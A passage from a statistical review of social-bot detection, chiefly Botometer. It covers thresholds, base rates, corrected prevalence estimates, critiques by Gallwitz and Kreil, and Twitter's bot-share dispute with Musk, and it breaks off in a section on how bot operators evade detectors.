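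The reversal happens because many of the cryptocurrency tweets come from accounts scoring around 0.6, while more of the Apple tweets come from accounts scoring near 1. Suppose that of 100 tweets about a cryptocurrency, 30 come from accounts scoring 0.6 and 5 from accounts scoring 0.9, and that for 100 tweets about Apple the numbers are 10 and 15. With a threshold of 0.5, 35 of the cryptocurrency tweets and 25 of the Apple tweets count as bot tweets. With a threshold of 0.7, the counts are 5 and 15.

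Yang and colleagues conclude that the cryptocurrencies attract more automated activity overall, but that Apple attracts more highly automated accounts. This treats the score as a degree of automation, which the tutorial itself advises against. An account that scores 0.6 may equally belong to an ordinary person who is hard to classify. The p-values also overstate the evidence, because the tests treat every tweet as independent even though some accounts posted the same cashtag many times. One account repeatedly replied with the same cryptocurrency advertisement, which produced a visible spike in the scores for both SHIB and FLOKI.

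The threshold can also determine whether an effect is statistically significant. Using a CAP threshold of 0.65, Li and colleagues found that supporters of Extinction Rebellion tweeted significantly more after contact with a bot. At 0.70 and 0.75, the trend was similar but no longer significant.

### What each error costs

Maximising accuracy makes sense only if flagging a human is exactly as bad as missing a bot. Botometer's developers surveyed 731 visitors to its website in 2018 and found that occasional users worried more about humans flagged as bots, while daily or weekly users worried more about missed bots (Yang et al., 2019). The developers suggest that an occasional user may be checking their own account, whereas a frequent user might be an advertiser looking for a celebrity's fake followers.

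If someone can put a cost on each error, the best threshold follows from a short calculation. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a human and C_FN the cost of missing a bot, and suppose that an account has probability p of being a bot. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

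If wrongly flagging a person is as bad as missing a bot, any account that is more likely than not to be a bot should be flagged. If wrongly suspending a person is nine times as bad as missing a bot, a moderator should suspend only accounts whose probability of being a bot is above 0.9. An advertiser might consider missing a fake follower four times as bad as a false alarm, and should then flag every account with a probability above 0.2.

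The rule applies to a probability, which a bot score is not. To get from one to the other, a researcher needs to know how many times more common the account's score is among bots than among humans. Call this the evidence ratio, and let b be the base rate. The rule then becomes: flag the account if

evidence ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − b) / b.

If flagging a human is as bad as missing a bot, an evidence ratio of 5.7 is enough to flag an account when 15 per cent of accounts are bots. When 1 per cent are bots, the ratio has to exceed 99, or 891 if flagging a human is nine times as bad as missing a bot. Researchers with the same tool and priorities should therefore use different thresholds for populations with different base rates. As Gallwitz and Kreil point out, anyone who fixes a threshold implicitly assumes a base rate.

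### Precision by Bayes' rule

Precision follows from recall, the false positive rate and the base rate. Take N accounts with base rate b, recall r and false positive rate f. There are b × N bots, of which the detector flags r × b × N. There are (1 − b) × N humans, of which it flags f × (1 − b) × N. Dividing the flagged bots by all the flagged accounts cancels N and leaves

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

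The example in the first section had a base rate of 20 per cent, a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Bayes' rule gives a precision of 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67 per cent.

At the threshold with the highest accuracy, Varol and colleagues measured a recall of 89 per cent and a false positive rate of 15 per cent. If 15 per cent of accounts are bots, the formula gives a precision of 51 per cent, so nearly half of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

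### Three months of daily scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, two communication researchers, ran the most thorough outside test of Botometer. Every day from 3 March to 2 June 2019, they requested scores for the same accounts from version 3, the latest at the time. After excluding private, deleted and empty accounts, they had 374,724 valid scores for 4,134 accounts.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser deliberately chose accounts that a person could classify easily. The humans included 516 members of the German parliament and 502 members of the US Congress. The 928 "new bots" came mostly from the botwiki.org directory, and most identified themselves as bots. The researchers added 27 bots that tweeted in German as well as the 699 bots and 1,462 humans that remained from the collection labelled by Varol and colleagues. Botometer's developers had used that collection to train the version under test.

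The table gives the AUC for Botometer's language-independent score and for its English score.

| Accounts | Bots | Humans | AUC, language-independent score | AUC, English score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politicians and new bots | 928 | 502 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accounts labelled by Varol and colleagues | 699 | 1,462 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All accounts | 1,654 | 2,480 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| German politicians and new bots | 928 | 516 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
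| German politicians and German bots | 27 | 516 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Botometer was noticeably worse at classifying German politicians, even when its score didn't use the wording of their tweets. The lowest figure comes from applying the English score to accounts that mostly tweet in German, which its developers advise against.

The result for US politicians may overstate Botometer's accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil tested members of Congress in April 2018, and Botometer gave 47 per cent of them a score above 0.5. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4 per cent. They suspect that the developers had meanwhile added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the 0.93 partly measures how well the classifier recognises accounts it was trained on.

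AUC does not depend on how common bots are, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also simulated a more realistic population. They drew 100,000 accounts from their data with replacement, weighting the draw so that 15 per cent were bots. With all the accounts and Keller and Klinger's threshold of 0.76, precision was 0.59 and recall was 0.20, so 41 per cent of the flagged accounts were human and the detector missed four bots out of five. With only German politicians and new bots, precision fell to 0.24 and recall to 0.10, so about three quarters of the flagged accounts belonged to politicians.

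A recall of 0.20 is poor for bots that mostly announce themselves, but it does not measure how many covert bots Botometer would miss. Version 3 had few creative Botwiki bots in its training data, and might do better on covert spam bots similar to those it was trained on. The false positive rate is easier to interpret, because there is little doubt that members of parliament are human.

### Precision when bots are rare

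With a recall of 0.20, the detector flagged 3,000 of the 15,000 bots. If those bots made up 59 per cent of the flagged accounts, the detector also flagged nearly 2,100 of the 85,000 humans, a false positive rate of about 2.5 per cent. The same calculation gives about 5.6 per cent for the German politicians.

The table applies a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent to 100,000 accounts at different base rates.

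| Base rate | Bots | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15,000 | 3,000 | 2,125 | 59% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2,375 | 30% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 2,475 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 20 | 2,498 | 0.8% |

The number of humans flagged barely changes from row to row, while the number of bots shrinks. At a base rate of 1 per cent, a moderator who suspended every flagged account would suspend about 12 people for each bot. The same arithmetic applies to any detector, including one that looks for machine-written text.

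If the moderator wants 90 per cent of the flagged accounts to be bots at that base rate, a detector that flags 200 bots can flag only about 22 of the 99,000 humans. That is a false positive rate of 0.022 per cent, roughly 110 times lower than the one in the table. Even a detector that caught every bot would still need a false positive rate no higher than about 0.11 per cent.

It would also be hard to verify that a detector is this good. If a detector makes no mistakes on n humans, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 3/n (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). To show that the rate is below 0.022 per cent, a tester would need to run the detector on more than 13,000 accounts known to belong to people without a single false alarm, whereas Rauchfleisch and Kaiser had 2,480 such accounts.

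### What the complete automation probability assumes

CAP needs a base rate to turn a bot score into a probability. Yang and colleagues explained in 2019 that the training data cannot supply one because they are about half bots and half humans. Treating them as representative would lead users to overestimate the number of bots. The developers therefore used labelled accounts to estimate how often bots and humans receive each score, then combined those estimates with an assumed base rate of 15 per cent using Bayes' rule.

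Botometer's base rate of 15 per cent is the upper end of an estimate by Varol and colleagues. Gallwitz and Kreil object that the estimate came from an earlier version of Botometer, so the correction for the tool's errors depends on the tool's own output. Botometer used 15 per cent for everyone, although its developers acknowledged that a user might have better information and that a sample of suspicious accounts, for example, would call for a higher base rate.

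Anyone who knows the base rate of bots in their own sample can adjust a CAP value for it by hand. A CAP of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the account is a bot. The assumed base rate of 15 per cent gives starting odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, so the account's score raised the odds by a factor of 51. In a population with 1 per cent bots, the starting odds are 0.01/0.99. Multiplying by 51 gives odds of 0.515, or a probability of 34 per cent. The same account would have a 73 per cent probability of being a bot if 5 per cent of the population were bots, and a 5 per cent probability if 0.1 per cent were.

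The conversion works only if bots and humans in the new sample score much as they did in the training data. If 15 per cent of accounts are bots, as CAP assumes, and at least 65 per cent of flagged accounts are bots, then flagged accounts can make up at most 23 per cent of the total (0.15/0.65). Li and colleagues classified 47 per cent of their accounts as bots at a CAP threshold of 0.65, even though they also required one of their own classifiers to agree. This suggests that either bots were much more common in these conversations than CAP assumes, or people who tweet about climate protests score higher than the humans in the training data.

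CAP values are also not comparable with bot scores. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French study of how people react to fake news, presents 0.25 and 0.76 as the lowest and highest published thresholds, but 0.25 is a CAP value and 0.76 is a bot score. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser applied a CAP threshold of 0.25 to their simulated population, precision was 0.55 and recall was 0.29, so it was only slightly more lenient than a bot-score threshold of 0.76.

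In the tutorial's example, a bot score of 0.96 corresponds to a CAP of 90 per cent, which means that 10 per cent of the accounts scoring at least that high are human. Yang and colleagues mistakenly call this "a false positive rate of 10%", but it is one minus precision. With 15,000 bots and 85,000 humans, a detector with 90 per cent precision would flag at most 1,667 humans, even if it caught every bot, so its false positive rate would be no more than 2 per cent.

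Here the wrong name makes the detector look worse than it is. The reverse mistake is more dangerous, because a moderator who hears that a detector has a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent may conclude that 97.5 per cent of the flagged accounts are bots. At a base rate of 1 per cent, only 7.5 per cent of them would be.

### Accounts that cross the threshold

The daily measurements by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also show how often an account's score crosses a threshold. The table gives the share of accounts that scored above the threshold on at least one day and below it on at least one other during the three months.

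| Accounts | Bot score threshold 0.76 | CAP threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots labelled by Varol and colleagues | 13.9% | 17.7% |
| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans labelled by Varol and colleagues | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1.0% |

Bots crossed the thresholds more often than humans did, partly because fewer humans score near such high thresholds. Because accounts can cross a threshold over time, two studies of the same accounts a few weeks apart can count different accounts as bots, which makes either study hard to replicate.

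Because scores change over time, a moderator who checks them every day and acts the first time an account exceeds the threshold will wrongly flag a larger share of people than the false positive rate for a single day. At least 7.4 per cent of the German politicians would have been flagged this way at some point within three months. Requiring a high average over several weeks would avoid many of these false alarms, but it would also leave real bots active for longer.

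### Which people get flagged

Classifiers wrongly flag some kinds of users as bots more often than others. Varol and colleagues examined accounts that their annotators had labelled human but the classifier had labelled bots. Some posted automatically from other apps, some were unusually active and retweeted a lot, and some belonged to organisations and were run by several people. People who tweeted in more than one language also tended to get high scores.

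Accounts that rarely tweet can also get high bot scores. Gallwitz and Kreil inspected 109 followers of German parties that scored above 0.76 on Botometer, and judged all of them human. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, including a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017. When Gallwitz and Kreil opened new accounts and posted a single tweet, Botometer gave them scores close to the maximum. Six of the 109 had tweeted through a game app, which often rewards players for advertising their progress.

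They also checked 121 accounts that a published study of vaccine tweets had counted as bots at a threshold of 0.5. They found signs of automation in only five, none of which was spreading criticism of vaccines. Many of the others belonged to doctors, researchers and health organisations. Gallwitz and Kreil cite two similar checks by other teams. In a random sample of 500 accounts from the debate about face masks, Botometer flagged 29 and the researchers found no bots. In a study of opinions on vaccines, 67 of 68 flagged accounts were human.

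These checks are strong evidence that the flagged accounts in such studies were mostly people, but weaker evidence that Botometer cannot recognise a bot. Five of 121 flagged accounts were bots, a precision of 4 per cent. A detector with the error rates in the base-rate table would have the same precision if about one account in 190 were a bot. The sample of 500 contained no bots, so every flag was bound to be wrong, however good the detector was.

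### Objections and advice on validation

In the tutorial, Yang and colleagues accuse some critics of picking small groups of accounts with high false positive rates and concluding that no detector is valid, or that social bots do not exist. Gallwitz and Kreil report that in 2019 Botometer flagged as bots 12 per cent of Nobel laureates, 18 per cent of Reuters journalists and 36 per cent of staff at the German news agency dpa. Those rates are alarming for journalists, but the complaint has some merit because they don't show how often Botometer wrongly flags ordinary users.

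The charge does not fit Rauchfleisch and Kaiser. More than half of the accounts they studied came from the developers' own collection, and they consider Botometer useful as one step in an investigation where people also examine the accounts. The developers' more specific objection to this study was that some of the German politicians might really have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser therefore checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. One had connected her Facebook page so that her posts also appeared on Twitter, and most of the others had been inactive.

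Botometer's developers responded to the criticism by adding bots and politicians from the study to the training data of version 4. This should reduce errors on politicians, but those accounts can no longer serve as an independent test. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accept that version 4 performs better overall, but think the problems with other languages and changes over time remain.

Both sides recommend that researchers hand-label a sample of the accounts in their own data. Yang and colleagues suggest using the sample first to decide whether Botometer is useful, and then to find the threshold that best suits the purpose, for instance by minimising false positives. If labelling is impossible, they advise repeating the analysis with several thresholds. This would have exposed the problem with the cashtags, but it cannot detect an error that affects every threshold, such as misclassifying a group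 of people who all score close to 1.

They also recommend comparing whole distributions of scores, which requires no threshold. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* does this and reports a median daily bot score of 0.22 for vaccine tweets in general and 0.25 for those linking to unreliable sources, a statistically significant difference. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against relying on distributions, because in their study these differed even between datasets with the same share of bots and between groups that contained only humans. A gap of 0.03 could mean that more bots share unreliable links, or that the people who share them tweet in a slightly more bot-like way.

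Rauchfleisch and Kaiser want researchers who count bots to inspect every flagged account, or a random sample if there are too many, and to publish the account numbers so that others can check. They also recommend sampling each language and topic separately and repeating the test over time. *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* took a cautious approach, examining all 272 profiles that scored above 0.4 and, given Botometer's record of false positives, excluding none.

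Inspecting flagged accounts gives an estimate of precision, but recall is much harder to measure. In the example with 1 per cent bots, the detector leaves 97,325 accounts unflagged, and 800 of them are bots. A random sample of 500 unflagged accounts would contain about four bots on average, too few for a reliable estimate.

Hand labels also contain errors. Varol and colleagues' annotators spent a little over half a minute on each account, and any two of them agreed only 75 per cent of the time. Gallwitz and Kreil add that people who have read about armies of bots expect to find many and label accordingly. At a base rate of 1 per cent, an annotator who mistakes one human in a hundred for a bot will mislabel about as many humans as there are real bots.

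## Estimating what share of accounts are bots

Studies that count bots usually report the share of accounts scoring above a threshold as if it were the share of bots. This estimate is wrong unless false positives and missed bots cancel out, but a researcher who knows the detector's error rates can correct it.

### From the flagged share to the base rate

Let q be the flagged share, p the base rate and FPR the false positive rate. Flagged bots make up recall × p of all accounts, and flagged humans make up FPR × (1 − p), so

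q = recall × p + FPR × (1 − p).

Multiplying out the bracket gives q = FPR + p × (recall − FPR), and solving for p gives

p = (q − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a population contains no bots, q equals the false positive rate, and a researcher who skips the correction will report that share of accounts as bots.

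In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's simulated population, 15 per cent of accounts were bots, but Botometer flagged only 5.09 per cent of all accounts at a threshold of 0.76. Suppose a researcher knows the flagged share and the recall of 0.20 but must assume a false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 2.45% | 15% |
| 3.5% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

The first row gives the right answer because it uses 2.45 per cent, the actual rate in the simulation. Raising the assumed rate by about two and a half percentage points reduces the estimated share of bots almost to zero. With 5.6 per cent, the rate for German politicians, the estimate is negative, so at least one of the error rates must be wrong for this population.

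The estimate is so sensitive because the formula divides by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. Here that difference is 0.1755, and dividing by it multiplies any error in q by 5.7. If recall were 0.90, the multiplier would be only 1.1. A strict threshold flags fewer people by mistake, but it usually lowers recall and can make the detector much worse at estimating the share of bots.

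### The charge of circular reasoning

Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting bots with a classifier is circular, because every threshold implies an assumed base rate, which is what the researchers want to measure. Researchers can find as many or as few bots as they expect by lowering or raising the threshold. Gallwitz and Kreil compare this to tilting a patient's bed until the blood pressure reading looks right. In their view, counting flagged accounts would work only if the scores of bots and humans hardly overlapped.

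This objection holds for raw counts but not for corrected ones. Suppose 10 per cent of accounts are bots. The detector flags 26 per cent of accounts at a low threshold, where its recall is 0.80 and its false positive rate is 0.20. It flags 5.8 per cent at a high threshold, where its recall is 0.40 and its false positive rate is 0.02. The formula corrects both figures to 10 per cent, and the researcher does not need to know the base rate beforehand.

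The researcher does have to know how often the detector errs on the accounts in the study, and error rates measured on other accounts are a poor substitute. In tests by Gallwitz and Kreil in May 2019, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 ranged from 0.4 per cent for members of Congress to 36 per cent for staff of the news agency dpa. The rate for Congress had been 47 per cent the year before. Recall also varied. Botometer missed 36 per cent of the bots in a set by *New Scientist* and 61 per cent of those from Botwiki.

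Suppose a study flags 10 per cent of its accounts as bots. Using the false positive rate for Congress and the recall for Botwiki's bots, the corrected share of bots is about 25 per cent. Using the 10.5 per cent false positive rate for NASA-related accounts instead, it is below zero. Researchers can therefore avoid the circularity in principle, but only if they measure the error rates on the accounts they are studying.

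### The followers of German parties

Keller and Klinger scored the followers of seven German parties before and during the 2017 election campaign. The number of accounts rose from 638,674 to 838,026, and the share they counted as bots rose from 7.1 to 9.9 per cent. The increase could be real even if both figures are wrong, as long as the false positive rate stayed the same, but that rate may have changed because the mix of accounts did. The counts imply about 37,600 additional flagged accounts among 199,000 additional followers. Some of the flagged accounts may have belonged to people who joined to follow the election and hardly ever posted, since Botometer often flags such accounts. The share of active bots stayed roughly the same, which fits this explanation. The most popular and most active of the supposed bots also used few political hashtags, and almost none about German politics.

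Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, 0.76. Botometer flagged 270,572 of the 521,991 followers who had tweeted at least once, or 51.8 per cent. At a threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged 67 per cent. The repeat left out accounts that had never tweeted, which Botometer cannot score, so the two groups of followers may not be fully comparable. This exclusion cannot explain the whole jump, because 270,572 accounts would still be 32 per cent of the original 838,026.

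Either bots had multiplied in 20 months or Botometer was mistaking many people for bots. To find out, the pair sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, which gave the 109 accounts described in the previous section. They examined posting times, the apps used to tweet, and conversations with other users, and judged the accounts to be human. Apart from the accounts with a single tweet, many had been inactive for months or years.

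If that judgement is right, Botometer's false positive rate among these followers was about 50 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for German politicians in the same spring and at the same threshold. A researcher who corrected the 51.8 per cent using the politicians' false positive rate and a recall of 0.20 would estimate that bots made up more than 300 per cent of the followers.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of bots following the parties is zero, compared with the 83,000 implied by the original study. Their sample does not support quite so low a figure, because finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with a true share of up to 2.7 per cent. Even if bots were no more common among the unflagged accounts, which nobody inspected, up to about 14,000 bots could have been following the parties.

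Keller and Klinger did not share their raw data. According to Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, an earlier article by the two critics, Keller supplied four hand-picked examples of social bots on request. All four accounts belonged to German businesses that had nothing to do with politics, and none appeared to be automated. This is the critics' account, but examples picked to support a finding should have been among the clearest.

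### A count corrected by hand inspection

Gallwitz and Kreil drew their sample of vaccine accounts from a list shared by Adam Dunn and colleagues, whose study had used Botometer to score 5,124,906 accounts. Of these, 197,971, just under 4 per cent, scored above 0.5. Gallwitz and Kreil selected every 1,500th flagged account, 132 in all. Eleven no longer existed, and only five of the remaining 121 showed signs of automation. Gallwitz and Kreil estimate that the study had counted about 190,000 people as bots.

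A sample like this allows a correction that does not require the false positive rate. The share of all accounts that are flagged bots equals both q × precision and recall × p, so

p = q × precision / recall.

With q at 3.86 per cent and precision at 5/121, correctly flagged bots make up 0.16 per cent of all accounts. Botometer's recall on the two collections of known bots was 0.39 and 0.64. Dividing by these gives a base rate between 0.25 and 0.4 per cent, about a tenth of the raw count or less. Five bots are too few for a precise figure, and covert bots may be harder to catch than the known ones. Still, this correction is much safer than borrowing a false positive rate, because researchers can measure precision on their own flagged accounts.

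Dunn and colleagues concluded that people saw little content from bots. That conclusion still holds, because removing the false positives leaves even fewer accounts classified as bots.

### How far the bot researchers' reply succeeds

Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their labelling criteria within one paper and disclosed no rubric. They say the two labelled accounts that cross-post from other apps as human, and either ignored suspended accounts or treated them as human, depending on the analysis. A published rubric and several independent annotators would have made the inspections more convincing.

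However, different criteria would not have changed the results much. If all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample were bots, the total would be 16 out of 132, or 12 per cent. Eight of the party followers that Gallwitz and Kreil describe as examples had posted through a game, Facebook or Instagram. Counting all eight as bots would still leave 101 of the 109 accounts human.

The complaint that public figures are unrepresentative is fair, but it applies only to the tests on politicians, journalists and Nobel laureates. Gallwitz and Kreil say that hand-picked lists cannot show how reliable Botometer is in real use, so they sampled flagged accounts at regular intervals in the other two checks.

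Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field "fundamentally flawed" and write that they have yet to see one credible malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues are right that their conclusion is too broad. Gallwitz and Kreil examined studies that used a single detector, Botometer, and inspected only accounts it had flagged, so their samples contain no information about bots it missed or about groups that other methods might find. Their evidence is strong against two published bot counts, and it gives good reason to distrust any other count that relies on unchecked Botometer scores.

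The two sides disagree less about what future studies should do than their language suggests. Gallwitz and Kreil would ignore any claim about bot prevalence that doesn't include a list of accounts. Cresci and colleagues also want researchers to publish the accounts with their labels, where privacy allows.

### Nine to fifteen per cent, or under five

The most influential estimate for Twitter as a whole comes from Varol and colleagues. For three months from October 2015, they monitored about a tenth of all public tweets. They kept English-language accounts with at least 200 tweets in total and at least 90 in those months, which left about 14 million. A model trained only on older spam bots flagged 9 per cent of them. A model trained on the newer, hand-labelled accounts flagged up to 15 per cent, and models trained on mixtures of the two sets fell in between. The range from 9 to 15 per cent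 therefore reflects differences between models, not a margin of error around a corrected estimate.

The flagged share has to be corrected for classification errors. With the recall of 0.89 and false positive rate of 0.15 from Varol and colleagues' hand-labelled accounts, a flagged share of 15 per cent implies no bots at all. That correction is too large, because they drew the accounts evenly from the whole range of scores, which over-represented people with high scores and so inflated the false positive rate. A false positive rate of 0.05 would put the share of bots at 12 per cent, and a rate of 0.10 would put it at 6 per cent. The true share could also be above 15 per cent because, as Varol and colleagues point out, very sophisticated bots may have fooled the annotators.

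*Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) surveys published estimates and reports a range of about 9 to 21 per cent, with an average of 12.5 per cent, plus or minus 2. Averaging reduces errors that differ at random between studies, but not errors the studies share, such as wrongly flagging quiet accounts as bots.

Twitter's own figure was much lower. The company told investors that in the last quarter of 2021, false or spam accounts were fewer than 5 per cent of its "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that log in on a given day through its website, its paid products or apps that can show advertisements. The figure became the subject of a lawsuit in 2022, after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter and then tried to withdraw, accusing it of undercounting.

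Twitter's *Correspondence with SEC* (2022), a letter to the US financial regulator, describes how the company made its estimate. Every quarter, trained reviewers inspected thousands of randomly chosen daily users. Several reviewers judged each account independently, using private data such as contact information and registration details. They counted an account as false or spam if it broke Twitter's rules on spam and platform manipulation.

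Twitter checked 100 accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter, which is enough to keep the sampling error on an estimate of 5 per cent to about half a percentage point. Twitter was therefore right to dismiss Musk's complaint about the sample size in its court filing (reproduced in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Twitter v. Musk*, 2022). The accuracy of the estimate depends much more on how well the reviewers recognised false accounts. If they caught only half and never mislabelled a genuine user, a measured 5 per cent would mean a true share of 10 per cent. Twitter gave the regulator no error rates for its reviewers, and Hays and colleagues note that platforms may have an incentive to misrepresent how many bots they have.

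| Estimate | What counts as a bot | Accounts examined | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues: 9–15% | An account that resembles labelled bots | English-language accounts that tweeted about daily, from October 2015 | Botometer scores above a threshold |
| Twitter: under 5% | An account that breaks the rules on spam and manipulation | Daily users, late 2021 | Human review of a random sample |
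| Musk's experts: at least 10% | An account above an unstated Botometer threshold | Publicly active accounts, July 2022, converted to a share of daily users | Botometer scores |

The choice of accounts could explain the whole gap between the first two estimates. Musk's side said that about 70 per cent of daily users neither tweeted nor liked anything in public, and Twitter agreed that such users were the majority. If all of these users were human and 15 per cent of the others were bots, bots would make up 4.5 per cent of daily users. Both estimates could then be right under the same definition of a bot. The comparison is rough because six years separate the estimates and the accounts Varol and colleagues studied were unusually active.

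The definitions also differ, but the effect of this difference is harder to quantify. Twitter allowed useful automation, such as weather and earthquake reports, which Botometer is meant to flag. Someone who sent spam by hand broke Twitter's rules without being a bot. *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* (Varol, 2022) adds that both methods can overlook dormant accounts, which an operator may buy and activate later. *How many bots are on Twitter?* (Yang and Menczer, 2022) argues that the question in its title is difficult to answer and misses the point.

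False positives could explain the gap between the 10 per cent estimated by Musk's experts and Twitter's 5 per cent. If half the accounts the experts flagged belonged to people or to permitted bots, their figure would fall to 5 per cent, and the hand inspections had found far more false positives than that. Twitter's lawyers pointed out that Botometer had given Musk's own account a score of 4 out of 5. Silent users cannot explain the gap, because the experts put a third of publicly active accounts above their threshold and reached 10 per cent only after allowing for silent users. They did not say which threshold they had used.

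Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) compares bot scores from the two months before and after the takeover and reports that they rose, although Musk had promised to reduce the number of bots. The rise could be due to more bots, or to a change in which people were tweeting or how they behaved.

*BotPercent* (2023) estimates that bots made up 8 to 14 per cent of the users who liked, retweeted or commented on two polls Musk held about running the site, and suggests that they could have changed both outcomes. The list of voters is not public, so the bots' share of the votes is unknown. In the poll on whether Musk should step down as chief executive, 57.5 per cent voted yes. Even if bots had cast 14 per cent of all the votes, and all of those were yes, removing them would still leave yes ahead by 43.5 to 42.5.

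### Counting machine-written posts and LLM-driven accounts

The same correction applies to detectors of machine-written text, but their false positive rate is easier to estimate. Almost nobody posted text from large language models before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so the share of a platform's older posts that a detector flags is a direct estimate of its false positive rate there. If a detector with a recall of 0.80 flags 3 per cent of posts from 2021 and 7 per cent of posts today, about 5 per cent of today's posts are machine-written.

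This estimate still depends on the recall, which may be lower for newer models or when operators ask a model to write casually. With a recall of 0.40 and the other figures unchanged, the estimate would be 11 per cent. The false positive rate may also have changed since 2021, for instance if people have picked up phrases from chatbots.

The share of posts that are machine-written can also differ greatly from the share of accounts that are bots. If LLM-driven accounts post 20 times as often as other accounts, they write 5 per cent of the posts when they make up only about 0.26 per cent of all accounts. And some machine-written posts come from people who use a model to polish their own writing.

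Counting the accounts themselves is harder. Gallwitz and Kreil, for example, inspected accounts by hand and looked for signs of automation in their conversations. A language model can hold a conversation, so hand inspection may miss more bots than it used to. Cresci and colleagues write that AI-powered bots also evade current detection models. If a detector flags LLM-driven accounts as often as it flags people, recall equals the false positive rate and the formula divides by zero. The flagged share would then be the same whether 1 per cent or half of the platform's accounts were LLM-driven.

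## How operators evade scores and how detectors respond

A bot detector usually catches a smaller share of bots over time. Three processes can cause this, and they call for different remedies. *Selection* occurs when a platform removes the bots the detector catches, which leaves the ones it tends to miss. *Adaptation* occurs when operators change their accounts to avoid detection. *Drift* is change unrelated to evasion, such as changes in people's habits, in posting software or in the data a platform provides.

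### Selection, adaptation and drift

A detector's recall can fall sharply even if no bot changes its behaviour, because removing the bots it catches leaves behind those it tends to miss. Suppose a platform has 80 crude bots and 20 careful ones. In each round of checks, the detector catches each crude bot with probability 0.9 and each careful bot with probability 0.1, independently of earlier rounds, and the platform removes the bots it catches. The platform also has 1,900 human users. The detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them in each round, and those users get their accounts back on appeal. The table gives the average result.

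| Round | Crude bots | Careful bots | Bots caught | Recall | People flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 74 | 74% | 19 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | 9 | 35% | 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 16.2 | 2.3 | 14% | 19 | 11% |

No operator has changed anything, and the detector still catches each kind of bot as well as it did at the start. It has removed 85 of the 100 bots, but someone who tested it only in the third round might conclude that operators had learned to beat it. In practice the detection rate could fall even more steeply, because an account that hasn't changed will get much the same score at the next check.

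New bots limit the decline in recall, which settles at about 35 per cent if operators add 100 bots with the same mix before every round. Careful bots then make up 69 per cent of all bots on the platform, but only 20 per cent of the new ones.

Testing the detector on newly opened accounts helps to separate selection from adaptation. It will still catch 74 per cent of new bots if only selection is occurring, but a smaller share if operators have adapted. Drift can also change the false positive rate, because people's behaviour changes too. Drift does not necessarily make a detector steadily worse. *Agent or Human?* (2026), a study of detectors for computer code submitted by AI agents, found that performance fell and recovered between periods without retraining. Estimates of how much code agents submit could therefore rise or fall while the true amount stayed the same.

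Changes at Twitter caused drift for Botometer. Version 3 introduced features based on time zones, so that an account claiming to be on the US east coast would look suspicious if most of its followers seemed to be in Moscow. By 2020 Twitter no longer provided the time zone and language data. Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues therefore also tested a variant of version 3 with only the 1,160 of its 1,209 features that didn't need those data, in *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020), the paper behind version 4.

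A remedy for drift may do little against adaptation. *REPLICANT* (2026) tested malware detectors against both. Updating the detectors with newly labelled samples restored much of their ordinary accuracy, but most deliberate attacks still succeeded. Training them on samples designed to evade detection stopped nearly all the attacks but gave little protection against drift.

Selection can also distort the training data. *Co-evolutionary dynamics in social networks* (2013) treated accounts as bots if Twitter had suspended them within three months, which applied to about 1 per cent of users. It notes that earlier research had used suspensions as the "ground truth" for bot detection. A detector trained on such labels learns to find the bots Twitter already catches and to classify those Twitter misses as human.

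### Crude and careful spambots on Twitter

The best-known evidence that some bots evade detection comes from *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017), which produced the *cresci-2017* collection. The paper describes three groups of "social spambots" that posed as ordinary people. The first worked for a candidate in Rome's mayoral election. Its accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and they posted a few tweets a day, mostly quotations, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted the message within minutes. The second group promoted a phone app for hiring artists, and the third advertised products on Amazon. Both mixed advertising with harmless posts.

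For comparison, the researchers collected several groups of cruder bots, including 3,351 fake followers they bought in April 2013. They then checked which accounts Twitter had suspended after several years.

| Group | Average year of creation | Accounts | Suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2011 | 3,474 | 0.2% |
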